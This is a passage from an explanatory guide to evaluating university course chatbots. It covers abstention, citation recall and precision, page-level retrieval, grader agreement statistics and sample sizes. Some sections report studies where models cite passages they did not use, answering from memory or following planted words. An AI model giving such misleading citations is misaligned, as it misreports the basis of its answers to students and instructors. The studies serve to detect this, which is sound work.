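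Like any measure of grounding, the check passes the outdated open-book answer. If it is too literal, it could also attach a warning to a correct reply such as "You lose 20%", which follows from "10% per day" only after a multiplication. The model doing the checking can also make mistakes.

Jill Watson's search first gives the model five passages. If the model replies that the information is missing, the search gives it the next five, up to a total of 20. This should reduce needless abstentions, because the answer may be in a later batch. But for an unanswerable question, the model has to decline four times in a row. If it declined correctly 90% of the time and its lapses were independent, it would decline all four times only 66% of the time (0.9^4).

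Taneja and colleagues compared Jill Watson with OpenAI's Assistants service and with Jill Watson's predecessor, which relied on a database of course information and a list of common questions. Four students wrote 150 questions from the syllabus, e-book and video transcripts of an AI course, including some that the materials couldn't answer. Human annotators marked each reply pass or fail against a reference answer, which was "I don't know" for the unanswerable questions. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.76 (kappa), where 1 is perfect.

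The paper gives harmful answers, meaning misleading ones that could hurt a student, as a percentage of failures. Converted into counts, the results look like this:

| System | Passed | Failed | Harmful answers | Harmful, as a share of all 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jill Watson | 115 (76.7%) | 35 | 2 (5.7% of failures) | 1.3% |
| OpenAI Assistants | 47 (31.3%) | 103 | 17 (16.5% of failures) | 11.3% |
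| Older Jill Watson | 39 (26.0%) | 111 | Not reported | — |

OpenAI's service gave more than eight times as many harmful answers as the service it was compared with. The published percentages, 16.5% and 5.7%, differ only by a factor of about three because they don't account for how much more often OpenAI's service failed.

The paper doesn't report how many of the 150 questions were unanswerable, so readers can't calculate either abstention rate. A system that wrongly said "I don't know" would fail the question without giving a harmful answer, so Jill Watson's low count of harmful answers could partly reflect needless abstentions. Search quality also explains much of the gap. Both newer systems used the same version of GPT-3.5, and the annotators suspected poor retrieval in 20 of Jill Watson's 35 failures and 70 of the 103 by OpenAI's service. The test is now mainly of historical interest,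 but evaluators who reuse its design would only need to count each kind of question to calculate both rates.

### Do the passages contain enough to answer?

More recently, researchers have tested whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer the question, which software can check before the model writes anything. Joren and colleagues call passages sufficient if they allow a plausible answer. The check doesn't require a reference answer, so a chatbot can run it while a student is waiting.

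In the databases course, exam passages that don't mention a room are insufficient for the question about the room. If the search returns both the old slides and the current syllabus, they contradict each other on whether the exam is open-book, so they are insufficient for that question unless something in them shows which is current. The old slides alone would count as sufficient, even though their answer is wrong.

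Joren and colleagues automated the check by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro a definition and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, compared with 81% for a keyword-style check that looked for the reference answer in the text.

An obvious next step is to make the chatbot abstain whenever the passages are insufficient. Joren and colleagues advise against relying on this alone, because the models they tested still answered correctly in 35 to 62% of such cases. Sometimes a model knew the answer from its training or could fill in a missing step. Sometimes it was probably lucky: a yes/no question gives even a blind guess a good chance of being right. ("Is the exam open-book?" is one of these, so a right answer to it is weak evidence that the chatbot found the rule.)

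The loss matters less for a course chatbot than those figures suggest. If the model can correctly explain a foreign key without the slides, forcing it to abstain deprives the student of a useful answer. But a correct guess about an exam rule could as easily have been wrong. The check can therefore be strict for course rules and looser for concepts, as with the standard for outside knowledge.

Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency check with the model's own estimate of its confidence and had the system abstain when the combined score was too low. Among the questions it still answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10% for several models. Evaluators can raise the cut-off to get fewer but more reliable answers. Training models on examples of "I don't know" worked less well, and the retrained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

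The same check helps explain needless abstentions. Suppose the instructor looks at the passages retrieved for chatbot B's 14 needless abstentions and finds that the answer was present in 5 cases and missing in 9. In the 5 cases, the model was too cautious, and a less restrictive prompt might help. In the 9, the search missed a document that was in the course materials, and the model was right to decline given the passages it had. Loosening the prompt without fixing the search would make the chatbot more likely to guess in those 9 cases.

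## Scoring source citations

A chatbot can answer the right questions and still cite the wrong source. The table lists five checks on a citation and shows how a reply to the late-work question could fail each one.

| Check | A reply that fails it | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| The reply has a citation | "You lose 20% of the mark." | The student has nothing to open |
| The citation points to a real document of this course | "You lose 20% (Student Handbook, p. 12)." | The course has no such handbook |
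| The cited passage supports the statement | "You lose 20% (Slides, Week 3)." | Those slides cover table joins |
| Every statement that needs support has it | "You lose 20% (Syllabus, Late work). You can also ask for an extension." | The extension has no source |
| The location is precise enough to check | "You lose 20% (Syllabus)." | The student has to search the whole syllabus |

Software can easily confirm that a citation exists and opens a course document. But a person or a language model has to read the cited passage to judge whether it supports the chatbot's answer.

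The cited document has to belong to this course because universities often run one chatbot for many courses. CourseChat, at the University of Lethbridge in Canada, keeps a separate collection for each course offering, since two sections of the same course can have different instructors and materials. If the databases chatbot cited another section's syllabus, the link would work and the passage might well support a 5% late penalty, but the rule wouldn't apply to this student.

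The statement that answers the question needs a source most. Greetings don't need one, and neither do invented numbers in a worked example, provided the reply makes clear they are invented. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a reply about how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The reply has five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice", which add nothing to the question, but none on the answer, "three months". A grader who checks only the citations present would miss that the answer has none.

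How precise a location has to be depends on the document. *BLADE* (2026) describes a course assistant that cites textbook excerpts and lecture transcripts with timestamps. Without the timestamp, a student might have to watch an hour of video to check one sentence. In CourseChat, each citation opens a card with an excerpt and, where available, the chapter, section or page. (CourseChat also displays a relevance score, but this measures how well the passage matches the question, not whether the answer is right.)

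The rubric's 0–2 citation scale covers whether a reply has citations and how many of its statements they support. A separate yes/no score is needed for whether the citations give a location within the source, because otherwise a chatbot that put "(Syllabus)" after every sentence could get full marks.

### How far automatic checks get

The easiest checks may give an evaluator very little information. When Shapiro and Lindemann compared language models for CourseChat in 2026, they asked each one 12 test questions and used software to check the replies for expected keywords and citations. All six models that returned any text passed all 12.

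Six models got perfect scores, and two others scored 0 out of 12 because their replies reached the chat window empty. One of those two had used its whole output allowance on hidden reasoning, and the other didn't work with the chat software. So the test could detect a broken set-up, but it couldn't rank the models that worked. One of the six with a perfect score was already in service, and in a separate test it attributed an equation to an exercise that didn't contain it.

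That separate test used 12 cases with fixed passages. A larger candidate model had to list its sources with exact quotations before answering, and software compared each quotation with the source text. Nine answers passed, but one of them was materially wrong. It was the answer mentioned earlier that turned a qualified benefit of holding cash into a guarantee. The software withheld the other three answers. Two lacked evidence, but the third was to a follow-up question that the model should have been able to answer.

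Twelve cases are too few to estimate error rates, but both kinds of mistake are likely to occur elsewhere. An answer can quote a source exactly and still misrepresent its meaning. A strict quotation check can also block good answers, so that students see needless abstentions. An instructor who adds such a check should therefore measure the needless abstention rate again.

### Citations and lists of search results

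In some chatbots, the language model writes citations into its answer, each next to a particular statement. In others, the software attaches a list of the documents the search returned. *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026) describes PeteChat, a course assistant designed to show with every response which course documents it retrieved. The design document calls these "provenance citations".

A source list attached by the software shows what the search found, but not what the answer is based on. If a student asks for an exam room that the course materials don't give, the software will attach the same exam passages whether the model admits this or makes up a room. The list will always contain real course documents, so it automatically passes the two easiest checks, but it doesn't link any document to a particular sentence.

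Evaluators can still use the list to see whether the search found the right passage, but it shouldn't count as citation support.

The two kinds of citation can look identical on screen. One way to tell them apart is to ask several questions that the course materials don't answer. If a full set of sources appears even under a reply such as "The course materials do not give the exam room", the software probably attached it.

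### Citation recall and precision

When the model does write its own citations, evaluators can count how many statements have support and how many citations contribute to it. The usual definitions come from ALCE, a set of questions and automatic measures that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced:

citation recall = sentences that their cited passages fully support / all sentences

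citation precision = relevant citations / all citations

To score recall, the grader checks whether all the passages cited for a sentence, read together, fully support it. For precision, a citation counts as relevant if the sentence has this full support and either the cited passage supports the sentence on its own or the other cited passages would not fully support it without that passage.

Suppose a student in the databases course asks about the project deadline and the exam, and the chatbot replies with four sentences and five citations:

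| Sentence | Citations | Supported? | Relevant citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group project is due in week 10. | Syllabus, Group project | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Late work loses 10% of the mark per day, for at most three days. | Syllabus, Late work; Syllabus, Group project | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The exam is closed-book. | Syllabus, Exam | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The exam is in the main lecture hall. | Syllabus, Exam | No | 0 of 1 |

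The passage on the group project doesn't mention late penalties, so citing it for the late-work rule is superfluous. The passage on the exam doesn't give a room. Recall is 3/4 = 0.75 and precision is 3/5 = 0.60.

A second source doesn't always lower precision. If the chatbot's second citation for the late-work rule had been a slide that repeats the rule, rather than the project passage, it would have counted and precision would have been 4/5 = 0.80. Gao and colleagues count redundant citations like this one because people often use them to make a claim more credible. Two passages can also count when neither is enough alone. If the software had split the late-work rule between two passages, the chatbot would have needed to cite both.

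Precision can improve without the answer getting any better. If the chatbot had made up the lecture hall without citing a source for it, recall would still be 0.75, but precision would rise to 3/4 = 0.75. Reporting only precision would therefore give the chatbot a higher score for leaving the made-up claim uncited.

Scoring by whole sentences is also rather harsh. "The exam is closed-book and takes place in the main lecture hall (Syllabus, Exam)" scores zero for both recall and precision, although the cited passage supports half of it. Splitting sentences into claims, as for factual correctness, avoids this. Similarly, if one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports only part of it, ALCE's automatic measure counts the second as irrelevant, whereas the study's human graders could give it credit.

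High citation scores don't guarantee a good answer. The open-book reply from the old slides, for example, would get 1 for both recall and precision. Gao and colleagues also point out that a system could copy the top search result, cite it, and get almost perfect citation scores. They score fluency and correctness separately to catch such shortcuts.

In 2023 tests, ChatGPT achieved 73.6% citation recall and 72.5% precision on factual questions about Wikipedia, but only about 50% for both on questions that needed longer explanations. The models tested are long out of date, so these numbers are a poor guide to how today's chatbots perform.

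A comparison in the same study is probably more useful now. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer the factual questions from memory, then used software to find and cite the best-matching passage for each sentence. Correctness dropped by only about 2 percentage points, but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%. Many of the answers were right but didn't resemble any passage the search had found. A course chatbot that answers first and looks for sources afterwards could have the same problem, especially if the lecture slides use their own terms.

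### Finding the right page

Textbook citations usually need a page number, and finding the exact page is harder than finding the right part of the book. *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a 628-page undergraduate mathematics textbook. GPT-4o mini wrote a question for each page, and two of the researchers, who had used the book as students, kept 477 of them. The table shows how often the right page was among the results.

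| Number of pages returned | Best search by meaning | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.6% | 57.9% |
| 3 | 91.0% | 78.0% |
| 5 | 95.8% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 92.9% |

With the best search, the ten pages a chatbot gives its language model almost always include the right one, so the model has what it needs to answer. But if the software cites only the top result, it will cite the wrong page for 31% of questions. The chatbot's answers can therefore be much more reliable than its page citations.

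In this study, letting the model choose the page made citations less accurate. When GPT-4o mini reordered the top five pages, the share with the right page first fell from 68.6% to 59.3%. It also sometimes gave page numbers that weren't among the search results. A newer model would probably choose better. With any model, invented page numbers are easy to prevent by having the model cite a passage by its label and the software look up the page in its records.

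Citing all ten pages would nearly always include the right one, but the student would have to read all ten. Chen and colleagues recommend showing three, which seems a reasonable compromise for a textbook.

They also looked at the 150 questions for which the best search put the wrong page first. That page was within two pages of the right one for 46% of these questions and in a different chapter for 35%, or about 11% of all 477 questions. They argue that near misses still help students, because a theorem and its proof are often on neighbouring pages. That is plausible for a proof, but a student looking for a deadline needs the exact page. Graders can record whether a cited page is exact, adjacent or elsewhere, and decide by question type whether an adjacent page is good enough.

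Students' own questions would probably produce lower scores, since 72% of the words in the generated questions also appeared on the page. However, the study accepted only one page per question, so it may have marked some useful pages as wrong. It also tested the search rather than finished citations, so an instructor still needs to check the page numbers that students see.

### Did the model use the source it cites?

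A cited passage can support a statement that the model would have written without it. If a student asks what a foreign key is, the model may answer from its training and then cite a slide that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and influenced it, which is stricter than using "faithful" to mean grounded. They use "post-rationalization" for cases where a model generates an answer first and then searches for a passage to cite.

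To test for this, they gave Command R+, a large model designed to write cited answers, questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They took a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage, and asked the question again. If the model cites by meaning, it shouldn't cite a passage just because the phrase was added to it.

When the original statement reappeared in the new answer, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was chosen at random, 57% if the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else. These passages were altered to attract citations, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

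Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still there. When words were planted in passages the model hadn't cited before, it cited those passages for 9 to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3% on a set based on other web pages.

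The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages that the answer cited, so without the planted words the model cited 100% of them. After planting, it cited 79 to 90% somewhere in its answer, so planting did not raise the overall rate. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the planted statement, the rate was 11 to 20%.

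Three other models were trained from the same base model with rewards for correct answers. None followed the planted words significantly less often, and one followed them slightly more often on the web questions. An instructor who switches to a model with better answers may therefore not get better citations.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for these results. Once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may be following the instruction to cite where the information appears. The results are good evidence that models place citations partly by matching words, but weaker evidence that the answers came from memory.

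van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a mechanism that fits this. They compared the internal activity of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, when it had a relevant document and when it had an irrelevant one. Its decision to cite relied heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. This process could run alongside the writing of the answer, without depending on where the answer came from. They worked it out on short questions with one-fact answers, so it may not explain citations in longer replies.

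Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models answer from memory. They changed a fact, usually a date, in all the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that relied on memory rather than the passages would still give the original value. For example, after they changed the date for the start of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866, a model answered 1037 and cited two of the altered passages.

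Across six open models, 1.2 to 15.7% of classifiable answers came from the model's memory rather than the supplied passages. In the four larger models, 89 to 100% of these answers from memory included a citation, a rate similar to that of answers drawn from the passages. A citation therefore did not show that the model had used the source.

The rate also depended on how implausible the new date was. In two models, it was 4.6% and 8.5% when the date moved by two to five years, but 16.3% and 17.6% when it moved by 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date is arguably right to do so, so the lower figures are probably the better guide. The largest model often gave the altered date but added that it looked wrong, which would help a student whose slides contain a typo. All six models are small by current standards, so a course chatbot's rate could be quite different.

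Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify which answers the model gave from memory, using software to check whether the cited passages supported them. The software did no better than chance. They conclude that support checks can't detect this problem, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. But in their test the altered passages contradicted those answers, so a careful reader would have caught the mismatch. The result is therefore better evidence about the software than about support checks in general. Their conclusion does hold in ordinary use, when the passage and the model's memory agree, because the passage then supports the answer whether or not the model used it.

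Another way to test whether an answer depends on a document is to remove that document and see whether the answer changes. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, did this one document at a time for a question about whether two film directors had the same nationality. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the output. This is a single example, and the method has a low threshold for influence, because it counts changes in wording even if the answer stays the same and sets the cut-off so that about half the documents normally qualify. Still, the example shows why evaluators should distinguish between retrieved, cited and influential documents.

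For a student checking one answer, it matters more that the cited source supports the answer than that the model used the source. If a slide correctly defines a foreign key, it makes little difference to the student whether the model needed it. Use matters more to the instructor, because a model that answers from memory may not change its answer when she corrects a slide or adopts a different definition. The main score should therefore measure whether the cited sources support the answers, with a few extra questions to test whether the model uses them.

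The date test is easy to adapt for this. Suppose the databases textbook says Edgar Codd proposed the relational model in 1970. The instructor changes the year to 1973 in a test copy and asks the chatbot for the year. If the chatbot answers 1970 and cites the altered page, it probably relied on memory. The instructor has to change the year everywhere, including headings. Abbas and colleagues at first left the original dates in passage titles, where the models could still read them, and this roughly doubled the apparent use of memory.

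## Samples graded by instructors

Instructors are the obvious choice to grade each answer 0, 1 or 2 because they know things that neither the documents nor an outside expert can supply. If the databases instructor announced in class that the project deadline has moved, an outside grader with the syllabus would still accept the old date. If the course draws its diagrams in one notation, an answer that uses another standard notation is correct but little help with the homework. Instructors also know which errors lose marks in the exam.

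Instructors can also tell what a student means. In *Specialist vs. Generalist Generative AI for Student Learning* (O'Dell and DeOrio, 2025), instructors judged student questions from a web systems course at the University of Michigan. The paper's example of a high-quality question came from a student whose file was passing "locally but not through the autograder", which an outsider would probably find vague. The low-quality example asked whether to throw an error if the templates directory doesn't exist. More than one project in the course uses templates, so this question is ambiguous, even though it looks clearer than the first.

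Many instructors aren't neutral, because they built the chatbot they are grading, as Borrás-Gené did. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people graded text written by language models. Of the papers that described their graders at all, 13% used their own authors.

The order of the answers affects scores too. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 people scored the same five items in different orders. The two weakest items got lower scores when they came later, and the strongest got a somewhat higher one, probably because people avoid extreme scores until they have seen the other items. Fatigue can't explain this effect, since there were only five items. An instructor grading 80 replies may also get tired and stop opening the citations.

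Different instructors also apply different standards. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave 28 graders the same rubric and 40 beginners' Java programs each. Agreement on correctness averaged 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers also included one program twice without telling the graders. Of the 22 who didn't notice, only one gave it the same four grades both times. In an earlier study they describe, 30 instructors graded two solutions to a calculus problem. Twelve preferred one solution, 13 preferred the other and five scored them equally.

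These results are a good reason not to assume that two instructors will apply a rubric the same way, although a short factual reply should be easier to grade than a program.

### A grading procedure

Graders should start with ten or so answers that won't count towards the final score. Each grader scores them alone, and then the group compares scores and discusses the differences. Messer and colleagues cite a review of 75 studies, which found that rubrics can make grading more reliable if they score qualities separately, fit the topic and come with examples or training. The examples should include awkward cases, such as a reply that gives the daily late penalty but not the total. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of feedback on fiction, made graders pass a quiz on stories that experts had already graded. It also checked their work after every batch and had other people regrade about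 360 responses.

Raters can still disagree after training. Mei and colleagues spent three weeks training the people who coded papers for their review, but agreement reached only 73%, even though most of the questions just asked whether a paper reported something.

The next step is to hide which system wrote each answer. A colleague can collect the replies in a spreadsheet and replace the chatbots' names with codes. Some replies will still be recognisable from their length or a list of sources at the end, so it helps to remove the list while graders score correctness and restore it when they score citations. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders also receive information in stages. They write their own criteria before they see the answer, and grade it before they see any automated score.

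Shuffling the answers separately for each grader, as *DARC* (2026) does, can help reduce the effects of order and fatigue. If everyone grades chatbot A's answers before chatbot B's, fatigue will affect B's grades more.

Two people should independently grade the same random subset of the sample. If the second grader sees only the answers that the first one failed, she can correct wrong fails but not wrong passes, so her changes can only raise the chatbot's score.

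Evaluators should calculate agreement from the original scores, before the instructors discuss them. The instructors should then settle their differences by discussion. Only about 30% of the papers in Mei's review explain how they resolved disagreements, and nearly a quarter of those averaged the scores. Averaging is a bad idea with the 0–2 scales. If one instructor gives a reply 0 for contradicting an exam rule and the other gives it 2, the average is 1, which means "leaves out part of what the student asked". Neither instructor thinks that, and the cap no longer applies to the reply.

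Disagreements between graders often come from the rubric, so it is worth revising before the final round. A bad rubric can mislead even careful graders. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced people chose the better of two responses 100 times. With rubrics written by a language model, their accuracy fell to 61%, when guessing would get about 50%. After a revision, graders need to rescore anything they graded with the old rubric.

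### Measuring agreement

Suppose two instructors each pass or fail the same 50 answers from the databases chatbot.

| | Second instructor passes | Second instructor fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First instructor passes** | 40 | 3 |
| **First instructor fails** | 3 | 4 |

They agree on 44 of the 50 answers, so raw agreement is 0.88. But each of them passes 86% of the answers, and two people who did that at random would also agree most of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

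kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both would pass an answer 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 of the time and both would fail it 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.02 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.76, and

kappa = (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.50

The instructors' agreement was halfway between chance and perfect. Each failed seven answers, but only four of these were the same. Whether that is good enough depends on how the scores will be used. The instructors can probably agree that this chatbot is mostly right, but a list of its errors would depend heavily on which of them wrote it.

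Like the intraclass correlation, kappa drops when nearly all the scores are the same. If the instructors had both passed 22 answers, both failed 22 and disagreed on the same six, raw agreement would still be 0.88 but kappa would be 0.76. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.027 on one item of a checklist for psychiatric care. A good chatbot gets mostly passing scores, so an evaluation should give the raw agreement and the table of counts along with kappa.

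Fifty answers also give only a rough estimate of kappa. An approximate standard error is

standard error = √(observed × (1 − observed) / n) / (1 − chance)

which is 0.19 here. Kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.88 (0.50 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors).

### Agreement on graded scales

Plain kappa counts a 1 against a 2 as just as bad as a 0 against a 2. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Li, Gao and Yu (2023), in *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, give the usual weights:

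credit = 1 − (gap between the two scores / largest possible gap)^m

With linear weights, m is 1, and a one-level gap on the 0–2 scale earns a credit of 0.5. With quadratic weights, m is 2 and the same gap earns 0.75. Weighted kappa then uses the kappa formula with average credit in place of agreement. Here are made-up correctness scores for 50 answers:

| | Second gives 0 | Second gives 1 | Second gives 2 |
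|---|---|---|---|
| **First gives 0** | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **First gives 1** | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| **First gives 2** | 0 | 4 | 28 |

The same scores give a plain kappa of 0.54, a linear weighted kappa of 0.64 and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.75, so a report of "kappa = 0.75" is hard to interpret if it doesn't name the weights. Li, Gao and Yu recalculated the agreement in a medical study with three ordered categories, and one published value of 0.48 became 0.38 with linear weights and 0.40 with quadratic weights. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* recommends reporting linear weighted kappa for agreement between graders, along with a simple measure such as the share of identical scores.

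The rubric's cap makes a gap between 0 and 1 matter more than a gap between 1 and 2, and neither set of weights reflects this. Instructors who use the cap should also calculate unweighted kappa for pass and fail. They should count disagreements over the dash separately, since it means "doesn't apply" and isn't a level on the scale.

Cohen's kappa, the version used so far, needs exactly two graders who both score every answer. If four teaching assistants share the work and some answers have two scores while others have three, Krippendorff's alpha is a better choice:

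alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For a graded scale, the disagreement between two scores can be measured as their squared difference. In the table above, 12 of the 50 pairs differ by one level, so the average disagreement is 12/50 = 0.24. Pairing all 100 scores at random gives an average of 0.99, so alpha is 1 − 0.24/0.99 = 0.76, very close to the quadratic kappa. Messer and colleagues cite 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions, far above the 0.2 their graders reached.

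Even perfect agreement can be wrong, for example if both instructors are remembering last year's late penalty.

### The Michigan study

O'Dell and DeOrio built six GPT-4 chatbots for a web systems course with five programming projects and, they report, more than 400 students each semester. One chatbot searched the materials for all five projects, and each of the others covered a single project. Both kinds retrieved up to four documents per question from project specifications, tutorials, slides, transcripts and old forum threads. For comparison, they used ChatGPT Pro, also with GPT-4 but without the course materials.

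After filtering, they had 2,878 questions from the course forum. To decide how many to test, they used the standard formula for estimating a percentage to within a margin E:

n₀ = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

With p = 0.5, the most cautious assumption, and E = 0.05, this gives 385. A correction for drawing from a limited collection of N questions lowers it:

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / N) = 385 / (1 + 384 / 2,878) = 340

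The researchers set aside 340 questions and put the other threads in the chatbots' files. For each question, one instructor prompted the all-project chatbot, the chatbot for that project, and ChatGPT, then judged the replies. A reply counted as correct if it was right "considering the student's prompt in isolation", and as helpful if it would help the student make progress and be reasonable advice from course staff.

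| | All-project chatbot | One-project chatbots | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 77% | 70% |
| Helpful | 70% | 70% | 26% |
| Best reply (ties allowed) | 56% | 59% | 9% |

ChatGPT was correct nearly as often as the others but seldom helpful, so instructors grading only correctness would have missed most of the difference between the chatbots. One student asked whether timestamps on a page should update in real time, on reload or not at all. The course chatbots answered that real-time updates weren't necessary, while ChatGPT discussed the merits of each option. O'Dell and DeOrio report that some of ChatGPT's replies counted as correct only because they were long enough to include the right answer among several others.

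The study makes a good case that a course chatbot is more useful than plain ChatGPT for project questions. The documents may not explain the whole difference, since the course chatbots also had a prompt that described the projects and asked for short replies. The study equates an incorrect reply with a hallucination and has no category for "I don't know", even though the prompt told the chatbots to give that reply when they lacked an answer. The test questions came from the same forum as the threads in the chatbots' files, so the files probably still contained near-copies of some test questions.

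Only one instructor graded each question, so agreement between instructors can't be measured, and some may have graded more generously than others. This matters less for comparing the chatbots, because the same instructor graded all three replies to a question. It matters more for the 80% figure and for comparing projects. The one-project chatbots were correct on 100% of Project 1 questions but only 65% for Projects 2 and 5. If different instructors graded different projects, their standards could explain part of that difference.

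The grading wasn't blind either, because the instructor who judged the replies had typed the question into each chatbot. Two people whom O'Dell and DeOrio thank for helping with the evaluation had co-written an earlier paper with them about a custom course chatbot. None of this is likely to produce a gap as large as 70% to 26%, but it could affect smaller gaps.

### Comparing chatbots on the same questions

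O'Dell and DeOrio compared the chatbots with chi-square tests. Across the three kinds of chatbot, the p-value was 0.012 for correctness and close to zero for helpfulness. (The p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if the chatbots were equally good.) The all-project and one-project chatbots did not differ significantly in correctness (p = 0.51) or helpfulness (p = 0.93).

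All the chatbots answered the same 340 questions, and a hard question is usually hard for every chatbot. This test instead treats the replies as if each chatbot had received a separate set of questions. A paired test, such as McNemar's, accounts for the shared questions by looking only at those that one chatbot got right and the other got wrong. If the two are equally good, each is equally likely to have got any one of those questions right.

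From the rounded percentages, the all-project chatbot got about 10 more questions right than the one-project chatbots. That could come about in very different ways:

| Only the all-project chatbot was right | Only the one-project chatbot was right | Paired p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 50 | 0.39 |

The paper doesn't give these counts, so readers can't tell which row is closest to the real ones. The first row would be fairly strong evidence that the all-project chatbot is better, while the last would be almost no evidence. The finding that scope made no difference to correctness is therefore less secure than the p-value of 0.51 makes it look.

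The evidence for the all-project chatbot's lead over ChatGPT is stronger. Even with the smallest overlap between the two that 80% and 70% allow, a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.01.

An interval for the difference is usually more informative than a p-value. If b and c are the two counts in a row of the table and n is the number of questions:

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

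If one chatbot alone is right on 20 of 340 questions and the other alone is right on 10, the difference is 2.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 6.1. Treating the two sets of replies as unrelated would give an interval about twice as wide, from −3.2 to 9.1. Miller (2024) recommends paired comparisons for this reason in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and calls the gain in precision "free". Pairing requires no extra grading, only a record of which questions each chatbot got right. *evalci* (2026) describes software that does the calculation.

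### What sample size buys

A chatbot's score on a sample is an estimate of how it would do on all questions of that kind. The simplest 95% interval for a proportion p from n answers is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Miller recommends this kind of interval, but it breaks down in small samples. If the chatbot makes no errors in 20 answers, p is 1 and the margin is zero, as if 20 answers had proved it perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results where they knew the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

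(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

One assistant declined seven of eight questions outside its materials. The simple formula for a 95% confidence interval gives 65% to 110%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval is 53% to 98%, so the assistant might decline nearly all such questions or only about half. For the Michigan result of 80% correct out of 340, the Wilson interval is narrower, at 75% to 84%, because the sample is larger.

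When there are no failures at all, the highest failure rate that remains plausible, with 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If instructors find no errors in a sample of n answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chatbot's error rate is roughly 3/n. For 20 answers, the size of ChatEd's sample, the exact limit is 14%, so a chatbot that gets about one answer in seven wrong could still have no errors in the sample.

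| Answers graded | 95% interval if 80% are correct | Highest plausible failure rate if none fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% to 92% | 14% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 74% to 85% | 1.5% |
| 340 | 75% to 84% | 0.9% |

Increasing the sample from 20 answers to 100 greatly narrows the confidence interval for the share of correct answers, while going from 200 to 340 barely changes it. Halving the interval takes about four times as many answers. An instructor who only wants to know whether the chatbot is correct roughly 80% or 50% of the time can stop at 50 answers. To rule out a 1% failure rate on exam rules, she needs about 300 answers without a failure.

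These intervals also require the questions to be independent. Ten phrasings of the late-work question will probably all succeed or all fail together, so they provide little more information than one question. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller's formula for grouped questions tripled the standard error. No interval accounts for graders' mistakes or for a sample of questions unlike the ones students ask. None of the 284 papers in Mei's review calculated in advance how many answers were needed to detect the difference being tested.

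### Dividing a grading budget

Two instructors who each spent ten hours grading the databases chatbot, at five minutes per answer, could complete 240 gradings. They might use 40 to grade some answers a second time and another 40 for unanswerable questions. If the chatbot declined 35 of those 40 questions, the same 87.5% as seven out of eight, the interval would narrow to 74–95%.

That leaves 160 for answerable questions. To make the overall score as precise as possible, the number for each type should be proportional to

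share of real questions × √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the expected share correct. Common types get more answers, and so do types where the result is hard to predict. The table uses the made-up results from the earlier test of 80 questions as the expected shares.

| Type | Share of real questions | Expected correct | Equal split | By the formula | With at least 20 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | 60% | 90% | 40 | 82 | 78 |
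| Conceptual | 15% | 85% | 40 | 25 | 23 |
| Assignment help | 20% | 70% | 40 | 42 | 39 |
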